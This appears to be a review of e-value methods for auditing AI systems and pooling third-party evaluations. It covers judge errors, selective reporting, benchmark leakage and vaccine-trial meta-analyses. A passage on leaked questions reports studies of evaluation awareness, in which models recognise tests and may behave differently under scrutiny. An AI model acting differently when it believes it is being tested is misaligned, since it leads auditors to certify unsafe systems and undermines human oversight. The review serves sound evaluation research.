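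Zhou and colleagues set the target at 83%. An audit of the average would have passed the pipeline, although 11 of the 28 categories were below the target. Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, which is below the 5% minimum for a failure mode, so no category counts as one by itself. But the two worst categories together make up 7% and average about 63%, so the model's null hypothesis is clearly false.

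In 40 runs, with m = 40 and at most 400 comparisons, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told any category's accuracy. The same test as before had the most power and needed the fewest comparisons, apart from an auditor who knew beforehand which categories were weak. All 40 runs used the same 81 notes from one medical centre, so they show how fast the method finds a known weakness but don't show how often it would succeed elsewhere.

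Auditors who have no existing pool of cases must write their own or have a language model generate them, and then they usually can't tell how common such cases are in real use. Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure mode found this way may be smaller than the minimum size, and that a pass covers only the kinds of cases the generator produces.

### Choosing questions to estimate accuracy

Choosing questions carefully helps much less when the goal is to estimate average accuracy. Hsu and Shekhar used older models' results to predict which questions a new model would get right, then chose the questions that should narrow its confidence sequence fastest. To keep the estimate unbiased, they gave more weight to answers to questions they rarely asked.

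In tests on simulated benchmarks, no rule for choosing questions was best throughout, and picking them at random was often competitive and sometimes better. One reason is that a question the rule rarely picks carries so much weight that a single answer could wipe out the bettor's money, so the bettor has to keep every bet small. Predictions based on older models' records also helped less when the new model differed a lot from those models. The records are therefore least useful to an auditor testing a new kind of system, who would benefit most from asking fewer questions.

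### Ranking models

A leaderboard compares many models, and its operators usually update it as results come in. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten openly available models 20 times on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of the single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always because of three closely matched models.

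BB-EDGE runs an e-process for each claim of the form "model A is better than model B on this benchmark", so ten models give 90 claims. It certifies a claim only when the claim's e-value reaches 1/α plus the total amount by which other e-values fall short of 1/α. If α = 5%, 45 e-values are near zero and the rest are at least 20, the threshold is about 20 + 45 × 20 = 920. This rule is equivalent to closed testing with averaged e-values, and it limits the chance of ever certifying a false claim to 5%.

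Within each claim, betting unevenly across topics can produce false evidence that one model is better. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but A is better at algebra and B is better at geometry. A bettor who learns this and stakes more on the algebra questions will make money indefinitely, and the growing e-value will wrongly suggest that A is the better model. BB-EDGE prevents this by staking on each block of questions in proportion to its share of the benchmark, so that A's gains in algebra and losses in geometry cancel. Gao and colleagues prove that no other fixed division of nonnegative stakes removes the bettor's advantage in every such case. They also put the turns of one conversation in the same block, because those answers depend on each other.

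In simulations, a rival method that bets question by question controlled its error rate when all questions were alike, but produced false claims when the models' relative strengths varied between questions or when answers within a block were related. Both conditions are common in real benchmarks. Auditors who bet on the difference between two systems one question at a time could run into this problem, and the final e-value would not reveal it.

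On GSM8K, BB-EDGE settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs, while the fastest competitor with the same guarantee needed six. But the guarantee requires independent runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't ensure independence if the runs share a cache or provider-side state. A certified claim also applies only to the questions in the benchmark, so it doesn't show that a model is better at mathematics in general.

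### Judging an agent without an answer key

All the audits so far need someone to score each answer. When an AI agent changes software and then watches what happens, there may be no right answer to compare with, only noisy measurements. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) replace the missing scores with e-values. They run two e-processes for each of the agent's decisions, one against the claim that the decision was correct and another against the claim that it wasn't.

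In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose up to 50 changes each that would speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A change counted as correct if it reduced the typical running time by at least a set percentage. For each change, the researchers timed the old and new code on between 10 and 150 random networks, stopping early if either of two e-processes reached 100.

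To combine the evidence, they consider every possible way of labelling the changes as correct or incorrect. For each labelling, they add up the evidence against it to get an e-value, rather than multiplying it, because each change builds on earlier ones. They discard the labellings whose e-value reaches 10 (α = 10%), and the rest give a range for the share of correct changes.

Estimating how many of an agent's changes are correct is harder when the agent reacts to its own test results. In one example, an agent makes a good change, gets a false alarm about it one time in ten, and responds to the alarm with a bad fix. If the auditor picks separate weights for each labelling, the 90% confidence set misses the true number of correct changes 14.5% of the time. If the auditor uses the same weights for all labellings, it misses 4.5% of the time.

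For a minimum speed-up of 5%, the estimated share of correct changes was at least about 0.15 for Opus and at most 0.11 for Haiku. These bounds are guaranteed only on average over repeated runs, and are weaker than 90% confidence limits. The confidence sets showed that both models made some changes that sped up the code by at least 10%. Cho and colleagues ran each agent separately on one library and describe the comparison as a case study, so it is better evidence about whether the method works than about which model is the better programmer.

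## Which faults in the audits survive any combination rule?

The false-alarm guarantee covers only errors due to chance, such as an unlucky draw of prompts. The null hypothesis that the bets test is a claim about recorded scores on the auditors' own prompts. If the scores are wrong, or the prompts differ from real use, a correct conclusion about the scores can be false of the system. Adding more audits reduces the role of chance but doesn't fix these faults. If all the auditors share a bias, the false conclusion it produces therefore looks more certain as more of them take part.

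### A judge that is too strict

Suppose a system truly fails on 4% of prompts, which is within the 5% limit. Every auditor uses the same AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge catches every real failure but also marks 5% of good answers as failures. The apparent failure rate is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.8%.

With the earlier bet on 10%, the average betting factor is now 0.088 × 2 + 0.912 × (0.90/0.95) = 1.04. The auditor therefore gains money on average even though the system complies, and the money typically reaches 20 after about 256 prompts.

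Three auditors who each test 200 fresh prompts might record 18, 18 and 17 failures, for e-values of 14, 14 and 6.6. Each e-value is below the rejection threshold of 20, but their product is about 1,290. Their mean is only 11.5, but averaging just delays the error, because the mean will typically pass 20 too once each auditor has tested well over 256 prompts.

P-values have the same problem. An ordinary test of 53 failures in 600 prompts gives a p-value of about 0.00006. A Bayesian who takes the scores at face value also makes this mistake, but one who puts a prior on the judge's error rate can avoid it. The uncertainty about the judge then remains however many prompts the auditors add. Auditors can't estimate the judge's error rate from the scores alone, so their conclusion depends on that prior or on separate evidence about the judge.

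A lenient judge is more dangerous. If it catches only one failure in five, a system that fails on 8% of prompts appears to fail on 1.6%. The safety bet on a 2% failure rate then typically reaches 20 after about 190 prompts, and the auditor certifies an unsafe system.

Using a different judge for each audit helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built on openly available models carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier judges from different providers were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were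 independent.

### Adjusting the limit for the judge's errors

One remedy is to change the null hypothesis. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the apparent one:

apparent limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true limit.

FPR is the share of good answers the judge wrongly flags, and TPR is the share of real failures it catches. In the example, the apparent limit is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, so the compliant system's 8.8% is no longer evidence against it.

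The auditor can then bet against a flag rate of 9.75%. If a system truly fails on 10% of prompts, the judge flags 14.5% of its answers, so each flagged answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.145/0.0975 ≈ 1.49 instead of 2. Catching that system takes about 265 prompts, compared with 145 if the judge made no errors.

This assumes that the auditor knows the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues estimate them from a small set of human-labelled answers and make their test stricter to allow for the uncertainty. Their test uses a fixed number of prompts, so an auditor who wants to keep betting could instead use a 99% upper confidence bound on FPR, assume the judge catches every failure, and raise the threshold from 20 to 25. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, made up of 1% from the bound and 4% from the bet.

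That can greatly reduce power. If humans check 200 good answers and find that the judge flagged 10 of them, the upper bound on FPR is almost 10%, which puts the apparent limit just above 14%. The apparent failure rate of the system that truly fails on 10% of prompts exceeds this limit by so little that the auditor would rarely catch it. The method also produces only a decision, not an e-value that another auditor could multiply.

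A judge's error rates can also differ from one audited system to another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that graded AI agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest runs but 18–48% among the longest, although run length may not be the cause. An agent that works in long runs would therefore look worse than it is.

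Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and corrected each agent's score using the judge's average error rates, which they knew exactly. The corrected success rates were still off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average, and the correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When humans checked a random subsample of each agent's runs, the largest bias fell below 0.3 percentage points.

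### Checking a random subsample by hand

Suppose a human checks every answer that the judge flags and a random tenth of the others. The auditor gives each answer a score S:

- If the judge flags the answer, S is 1 if the human confirms the failure and 0 if not.
- If the judge passes the answer, S is normally 0. But if a human checks it and finds a failure, S is 10, because each checked answer stands for ten.

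The average of S is the true failure rate, whatever errors the judge makes. The betting factor is

1 + (S − 0.05)/0.95,

which is 2 for a confirmed failure, 0.947 for a score of 0 and about 11.5 for a failure that the judge missed. If the true failure rate is at most 5%, the factor averages at most 1.

With the judge in the example, this bet takes about 145 prompts to detect a system that fails on 10% of prompts, the same number as with a perfect judge. Humans have to label only about 33 of the answers. They would have to label more if the judge flagged more good answers.

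*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) proves that e-values of this form are valid, and warns that those calculated directly from an imperfect model's labels are not. The auditor must choose the unflagged answers at random, with known probabilities, because picking the ones that look suspicious would reintroduce bias.

E-values have an advantage over ordinary p-values here because human labels are expensive and auditors want to stop as soon as they can. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and updated the results after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every update in only 53.5% of the audits, while their confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. At the end of the audits, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval.

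Human reviewers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with human labels measures its agreement with those people, not its accuracy. If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the judge, the subsample won't reveal them.

### Publishing only the wins

Suppose each audit is a fair one-dollar bet that returns two dollars or nothing with equal chance if the system complies, and auditors publish only the wins. The e-values from five published audits then multiply to 2⁵ = 32, enough to reject a compliant system. If the auditors ran exactly five audits and published them all, the chance of this result would be only 1 in 32. If they publish only wins, they need ten audits on average to get it. Those ten audits would typically cost ten dollars and return ten, so together they provide no evidence.

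Averaging doesn't fix this, because the averaging rule requires valid e-values, and a result that readers see only because it was a win is not one. A valid e-value averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, but the mean of the five published e-values is 2. If each audit instead used an all-or-nothing bet that pays 20 one time in 20, every published e-value would be 20, and so would their mean.

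A complete register would allow a safe average. If auditors register a fixed number of audits before starting them, a reader can count every missing result as zero, which can only understate the evidence because e-values can't be negative. With ten registered audits and five published wins, each with an e-value of 2, the mean is (5 × 2 + 5 × 0)/10 = 1.

Auditors may, however, use earlier results to choose which audit to run next. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) explain that once researchers decide to run a second study, for whatever reason, its data are an unbiased sample, unlike the data from a study that reaches readers only because its result was satisfactory. Choosing the next study based on earlier results still distorts ordinary meta-analyses, a problem called accumulation bias, but e-values remain valid.

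*On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) gives the rule in betting terms. Researchers may change direction opportunistically, provided they make each bet before looking at the data and risk only the money left from the previous bet. An auditor breaks this rule by losing a dollar, saying nothing and starting again with a new dollar, or by trying three graders and reporting only the highest e-value. A developer who can block unfavourable reports can have the same effect even if every auditor is honest.

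E-values are better than p-values when results influence which audits take place, but not when they influence which results are reported. Selective reporting can even distort a product of e-values more than the result of Fisher's method. One e-value of zero makes the whole product zero, so hiding it leaves the product of the others, while hiding a p-value of 1 only makes Fisher's result somewhat stronger.

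A reader who knows the rule for publication can correct for it. According to *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), if a result is published only when its p-value is at most 0.05, a reader can divide the p-value by 0.05 for a broad class of tests, so a published p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.2. In the coin-like bet above, the average published e-value under the null hypothesis is 2, so dividing each published e-value by 2 brings the product back to 1.

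Usually nobody knows the selection rule. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that some forms of selective publication can badly distort the evidence and still be undetectable from the published results. Bayesian methods can include a model of the selection, but the answer then depends on that model. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) applied such an adjustment to over 68,000 meta-analyses. The median probability that an effect existed fell from 99.9% to 29.7% in economics, and from 38.0% to 29.7% in medicine.

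### Prompts that don't represent real use

Suppose a system fails on 20% of adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke failures, and on 1% of ordinary ones. If half the auditors' pool is adversarial, the failure rate in the pool is 10.5%. If only 2% of real prompts are adversarial, the rate in use is about 1.4%. A large e-value correctly shows that the failure rate exceeds 5% in the pool, but auditors would be wrong to conclude that it exceeds 5% in use. With a pool that is too easy, auditors would make the opposite mistake and certify an unsafe system.

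P-values and Bayesian analyses of the same scores also describe the pool. If auditors know how common each type of prompt is in real use, they can reweight the results with any of these methods.

A better solution is to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed the final reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

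The simulation was less reliable for exact rates. It predicted that the model would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. Outside auditors often can't see private conversations and must use public collections. Estimates from public collections were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for private conversations. Any sample can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones.

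*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) emphasises that real use also changes after release. A pool that was once representative may therefore stop being representative. Auditors can keep adding fresh samples to an e-process, but someone has to collect them from current use.

### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A benchmark leaks when its questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model fails on 8% of new questions but has memorised the answers to 80% of the benchmark. Its apparent failure rate is 0.2 × 8% = 1.6%. The rate would also be 1.6% if nothing had leaked but the model recognised 80% of the prompts as tests and behaved perfectly on those.

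Three auditors might then each see 3 failures in 200 prompts, which gives each audit a safety e-value of about 29. The mean and the minimum are both about 29, and the product is about 25,000, so all three rules, including the minimum, which is the strictest, certify a system that is over the limit. The p-value for each audit is 0.009, and a Bayesian who trusted the scores would also conclude that the system was safe.

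Auditors can reduce leakage by writing new prompts after the model is trained and keeping them secret. But testing through the provider's interface can reveal the prompts to the provider, so reusing them in monthly audits is risky. E-values help slightly because they let an auditor stop early and reveal fewer prompts. If auditors discover a leak, they should discard the affected audit whatever its result, since discarding only unwelcome results would be selective reporting.

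Test recognition is harder to prevent, and recent evidence suggests that it is common. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76–89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

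Models mention such suspicions far less often when they aren't asked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they very rarely did so in its tests. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer found that its model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was a test of attempts to bypass safeguards. Both reports caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

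The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 openly available models could detect tests better than chance. Changing how a harmful request was framed had a statistically significant effect in only 21 of 140 comparisons, but it raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results would be unreliable.

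The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

Simulated deployment reduces the problem of test recognition because the prompts come from real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that signs of test recognition appeared in their simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

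Auditors can also allow for a limited difference between behaviour in tests and in use, just as they can for a difference between two versions of a model. If the model behaves differently on at most 3% of prompts, they can certify a 5% limit by showing that the failure rate in tests is below 2%. A Bayesian could put a prior on the difference instead. Either way, the auditors need evidence from outside the tests, such as from monitoring real use, to justify the 3% or the prior.

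## Can e-values support a meta-analysis of third-party evaluations?

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of one question. Medical researchers have already run one with e-values, on trials of a possible Covid-19 vaccine. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) describes the method they used, Anytime Live and Leading INterim meta-analysis. Researchers multiply the trials' e-values and update the product whenever new data arrive, even from unfinished trials. They can also use the product to decide which trials to start, extend or stop.

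The arithmetic would work just as well for AI evaluations. But the trials gave the same vaccine to similar people and counted the same infections, while AI evaluators' tests are rarely that similar.

### When results decide which studies exist

Accumulation bias arises when earlier results influence which later studies researchers run or when they combine them, even if they publish everything.

The bias can go in either direction. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a false positive attracts further trials and so ends up in a meta-analysis, while a false negative ends its line of research. It also describes the opposite case, in which two trials that agree may settle a question but two that disagree prompt a third, so the meta-analysis contains a false negative by construction.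 AI auditing could easily work the same way, since a model that does badly in its first audit will attract more auditors.

In earlier work, ter Schure and Grünwald calculated how much this bias can raise the false-positive rate of an ordinary meta-analysis. They imagined a treatment with no effect, where a significant positive result always leads to another study and a significant negative result never does. A non-significant result leads to another study 10% of the time if it comes from the first study and 2% of the time if it comes from a later one. An ordinary meta-analysis at the 5% level then finds a false effect in 10% of the series that reach two studies and 53% of those that reach five. They chose extreme numbers to make the problem visible, but milder ones would also break the 5% guarantee.

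Statisticians can't correct this by subtracting the average bias, because the selection also changes the shape of the distribution. And nobody knows exactly how a research field decides what to study next.

E-values don't require knowing how evaluators decide whether to run another study, because that decision is just another stopping rule. At most 5% of all series of studies that start with a true null hypothesis will ever reach a combined e-value of 20.

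The 5% limit applies to all series together, including the many that end after one study. In the example above, only about one in 100,000 series reaches five studies. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms to 5% among these long series, so someone who looks only at the most heavily audited models could find a higher share.

### Evidence left over from a failed trial

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked developers of Covid-19 vaccines to show an efficacy of at least 50%, with evidence against an efficacy of 30% or less. An efficacy of 30% means that vaccinated people have 70% of the risk of unvaccinated people. If a trial has equal numbers in the vaccine and placebo groups, about 41% of the infections (70/170) will occur in the vaccine group. At 50% efficacy, one third will.

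ter Schure and Grünwald bet on 50% efficacy against the null hypothesis of at most 30%. The betting factors are

An infection in the vaccine group gives (1/3) / (70/170) ≈ 0.81, and an infection in the placebo group gives (2/3) / (100/170) ≈ 1.13.

The Pfizer/BioNTech trial had 8 infections in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. With unrounded factors, one euro grows to about 118 million euros. CureVac's trial of another vaccine had 83 infections in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group, and one euro grows to only 1.84 euros.

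CureVac's e-value of 1.84 was disappointing. The company had planned for an efficacy of 60% and 160 infections, which would typically have given an e-value of about 104. But the next trial of the same vaccine could start from 1.84, so it would need an e-value of about 22 to reach 40, the threshold at a one-sided α of 2.5%. Pfizer's e-value, which is in the millions, can't be included because it is evidence about a different vaccine.

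CureVac's own analysis used alpha-spending, a standard way to allow early looks at a trial, in which researchers fix a maximum sample size and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among a few planned looks. Ter Schure and Grünwald calculated that the final interval for efficacy ran from 25.3% to 57.1%, so it didn't exclude 30%. By then the trial had used all of its permitted false-alarm rate, which left no room to add later data to the analysis.

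### What the flexibility costs

The drawback of ALL-IN is a wider interval. The table compares the methods at the final analysis, using CureVac's plan as the example of alpha-spending.

| Method | Interval extends on each side by | Researchers must fix beforehand | Can they add studies later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | 1.96 standard errors | Total sample size | No |
| Alpha-spending | 2.00 standard errors | Maximum sample size and how to divide α | Not beyond the maximum |
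| ALL-IN | About 3.04 standard errors | α and the smallest effect of interest | Yes, without limit |

The 3.04 comes from the first real application, a collaboration on the BCG vaccine. Doctors have long used BCG against tuberculosis, and more than ten trials tested whether it also protected healthcare workers from Covid-19. ter Schure and colleagues combined seven of them and found a hazard ratio of 0.98, meaning that vaccinated workers caught the virus at 98% of the rate of workers not given BCG. The anytime-valid interval runs from 0.76 to 1.27, whereas an ordinary interval would have run from about 0.83 to 1.16.

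Five of the seven trials stopped recruiting early, and nobody can be sure whether disappointing results influenced those decisions. If they did, the ordinary interval could be wrong, but the wider interval would still be valid.

The collaboration could also draw a conclusion before any trial had finished. By the end of 2020, interim data from two trials, in South Africa and the Netherlands, were enough to conclude that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit. The seven-trial interval doesn't show this by itself, because it includes 0.8, the smallest benefit the collaboration had set out to find.

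Making an ALL-IN interval as narrow as an ordinary one would take about 2.4 times as much data, since (3.04/1.96)² ≈ 2.4. But ter Schure and colleagues point out that researchers can often stop much earlier, so the number of participants needn't be much larger on average.

The extra width of ALL-IN intervals is sometimes unnecessary. In response to the 2022 mpox outbreak, researchers launched five trials of the drug tecovirimat under a common World Health Organization protocol, and no trial's launch depended on the results of the others. The outbreak ended, two trials found no clinically relevant effect, and further trials became unlikely. ter Schure and colleagues say that ordinary intervals are valid here and that ALL-IN would make them needlessly wide. The same would apply if five AI institutes each agreed to test the same model once, on a fixed number of prompts, whatever the others found.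 ALL-IN is better suited to cases where new evaluators keep joining and earlier results influence who joins.

### How similar are AI evaluations?

Government institutes have tried to run the same tests on the same models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by their international network, the most recent in July 2025.

In the first, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The UK measured 94.8% accuracy, the US 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%. The institutes then shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected figure was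 96.2%.

An e-value would not have revealed this mistake in processing the answers. Suppose Singapore had used the bet on a 10% failure rate against the 5% limit. In 200 questions, its initial error rate of 10.1% would typically give 20 failures and an e-value of 62. The corrected rate of 3.8% would give about 8 failures and an e-value of 0.008. So the mistake could have produced enough evidence to reject a compliant model.

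On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately tested the model in different ways. The US institute spent extra time on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions without such reasoning. The scores were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. All three are valid measurements of what the model does with different amounts of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the best performance out of a model.

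The second exercise covered harmful requests in several languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and compared an AI judge with human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the institutes took a similar approach to AI agents. Two AI judges assessed whether agents had leaked private information or helped with fraud. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The humans could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, so the true disagreement may have been larger. Errors of this size would far exceed a 5% limit on failures.

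This part of the exercise also wasn't a set of independent audits, because Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes annotated translations of largely the same tasks. Combining the languages to support a claim about a wider pool of tasks would therefore require averaging their e-values.

The cybersecurity part came closer to what a meta-analysis needs. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two models on two sets of hacking tasks, starting from shared settings with ten attempts per task. They then varied one setting at a time and analysed all the runs together. The choice of task set had the largest effect. In one comparison, the better model solved 67.5% of tasks in one set and 10.5% in the other. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect overall, and doubling the text limit barely helped.

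Elicitation therefore mattered a great deal on SQuAD2.0 and little on the hacking tasks. Evaluators can't assume that a difference in settings is harmless.

### What reports contain

Guidance on reporting has improved. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the same network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells third-party evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions, and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. The guidance also treats preregistration as best practice, so an evaluator could register a bet along with the rest of the plan.

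However, it covers automated tests of capabilities, not tests of safeguards or of how often a model misbehaves. Its instruction that evaluators retain their logs also doesn't give other evaluators access to them.

It recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results only from another, typically 20–30% of the items. This makes combining evidence more attractive, because a benchmark of 200 prompts then leaves only 40 to 60 for the final test. If a system's true failure rate is 10%, 60 prompts typically give an e-value of about 3.5, far too low to reject the 5% limit. The product of the e-values from three evaluators, each using 60 separate prompts, would typically be about 41.

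Practice is further behind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluation reports give a single score with no measure of uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes current practice as either omitting uncertainty estimates or calculating statistics directly from an AI judge's raw scores. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues that the field most needs evaluators to release detailed results for each test item.

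### What varying results do to a test and an estimate

Suppose three auditors test the same system with 200 prompts each, but use different instructions. The system's true failure rate is 10% with the first auditor's instructions, 8% with the second's and 3% with the third's. Typical results would be:

| Auditor | Failures in 200 prompts | E-value (bet on 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 62 |
| Second | 16 | 3.1 |
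| Third | 6 | 0.0018 |

The product is 0.35, so the third auditor's result cancels the evidence from the first two. The mean is about 22, which is enough to reject the global null that the system is within the limit under all three sets of instructions.

Variation does much less harm when all the failure rates are well over the limit. If the third auditor had also found 16 failures, the product would have been about 610. Ter Schure and Grünwald make the same distinction for medical trials, where effects of different sizes don't interfere with a test of the global null but effects in opposite directions do. They therefore recommend grouping trials whose effects researchers expect to go in the same direction. Before seeing any data, the BCG collaboration decided to analyse healthcare workers and elderly people separately, because older immune systems might respond differently. AI evaluators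 could similarly separate tests with safeguards switched on from tests with them switched off.

A pooled estimate of the failure rate is harder to justify. The three auditors found 42 failures in 600 prompts, or 7%, but the system doesn't fail at that rate with any of the three sets of instructions. If the third auditor had tested 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the pooled rate would have been 4%, even though the system would be the same.

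The usual fixed-effect meta-analysis also understates the uncertainty in such cases. On SQuAD2.0, the US score was 82.7 with a standard error of 0.3, and the UK score was 73.3 with a standard error of 0.4. Weighting each score by its precision gives a pooled score of 79.3 with a standard error of 0.24. That standard error is smaller than either institute's, even though the pooled score is several points away from both of theirs.

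A random-effects meta-analysis treats the evaluators as a sample from a wider group whose true results vary. A standard version applied to the same two scores gives 78.0 with a standard error of 4.7. This represents the uncertainty better, but two evaluators provide very little evidence about how much a third would differ. In 2021, ter Schure and Grünwald listed anytime-valid intervals for random-effects models as a major goal for future work. They also doubted that researchers should use such a model to decide when to stop, since it may take many small trials just to estimate the variation between them.

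### Hierarchical models

Bayesian hierarchical models are the main alternative for estimating results that vary. They assume that each evaluator's true result comes from a common distribution, and estimate this distribution and the individual results together. Each estimate moves towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest case, with normally distributed results, the weight on an evaluator's own result is

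τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true results across evaluators and s is the standard error of that evaluator's result.

In the example with failure rates of 10%, 8% and 3%, suppose τ and every standard error are about 2 percentage points. The weight is then 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2, so each estimate moves halfway to the overall mean of 7%, giving 8.5%, 7.5% and 5%. If the evaluators' true results varied more, the estimates would move less.

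HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's software for such models, uses the score for each item and can include the effects of settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of an AI model's answers. Seah and colleagues used it for the cybersecurity runs, with tasks grouped by benchmark. They found that higher temperatures made one model worse and didn't affect the other, which they couldn't have learned from a combined e-value.

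*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. The methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates. On a benchmark for agents, when the amount of data varied, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much as those from a method that resamples whole groups. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly found in its report AI 800-3 that related models, when well specified, estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but relied on more assumptions.

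These assumptions matter most when there are few evaluators. With three institutes, the estimate of τ depends heavily on the prior, the distribution that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Seah and colleagues tried several model structures and kept the one that fitted best, and they gave some effects a narrower prior to help the calculation converge. These choices are reasonable when exploring data, but the result has no guarantee about false alarms. ter Schure and colleagues warn that convenient "noninformative" priors don't ensure that intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

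Evaluators can combine the two methods by using a hierarchical model of past audits to predict the failure rate that the next evaluator will find. That evaluator can then bet on the prediction, and the limit on false alarms holds even if the prediction is wrong. Evaluators can also use the model to describe how results vary, and use the e-value to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to reject a claim.

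### Which questions could evaluators pool now?

The best candidates for such a meta-analysis are claims that one fixed version of a model fails more often than a set limit on questions whose answers a program can check. Evaluators could draw separate prompts from a common pool, agree on the settings and scoring code, and multiply their e-values. Judging by the GSM8K episode, they should first run the shared code on a few practice questions and compare logs.

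Evaluators can also pool their evidence that a model has a capability, even if they elicit it in different ways. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model solves at most half of a set of tasks under every evaluator's set-up. Rejecting it then means that at least one set-up elicits the capability, and most of the evidence can come from one evaluator with a better set-up. Averaging the e-values is safer than multiplying them, since some set-ups may be weak. If the e-values are independent, the evaluators could instead agree to use half the average plus half the product. Leaked solutions can produce false evidence of a capability, but cutting off long answers can't, because it lowers the score.

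Evaluators can't yet reliably pool results from different set-ups to support the opposite claim, that a model lacks a capability. If three evaluators all made little effort, their combined results would provide strong evidence that the model can't do something it can.

Evaluators who want to combine rates of leaked data or assisted fraud would first need people to label a random subsample of each evaluator's runs, to correct for the AI judges' errors. To estimate an overall failure rate across evaluators, they would also need to fit a hierarchical model and decide which set-ups the rate should represent.

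If all the evaluators run the same fixed benchmark, they can multiply their e-values only for claims about average performance on those questions, and only if their runs are independent. Gao and colleagues point out that independence depends on how the evaluators collected the data, so nobody can check it from a finished table of scores.

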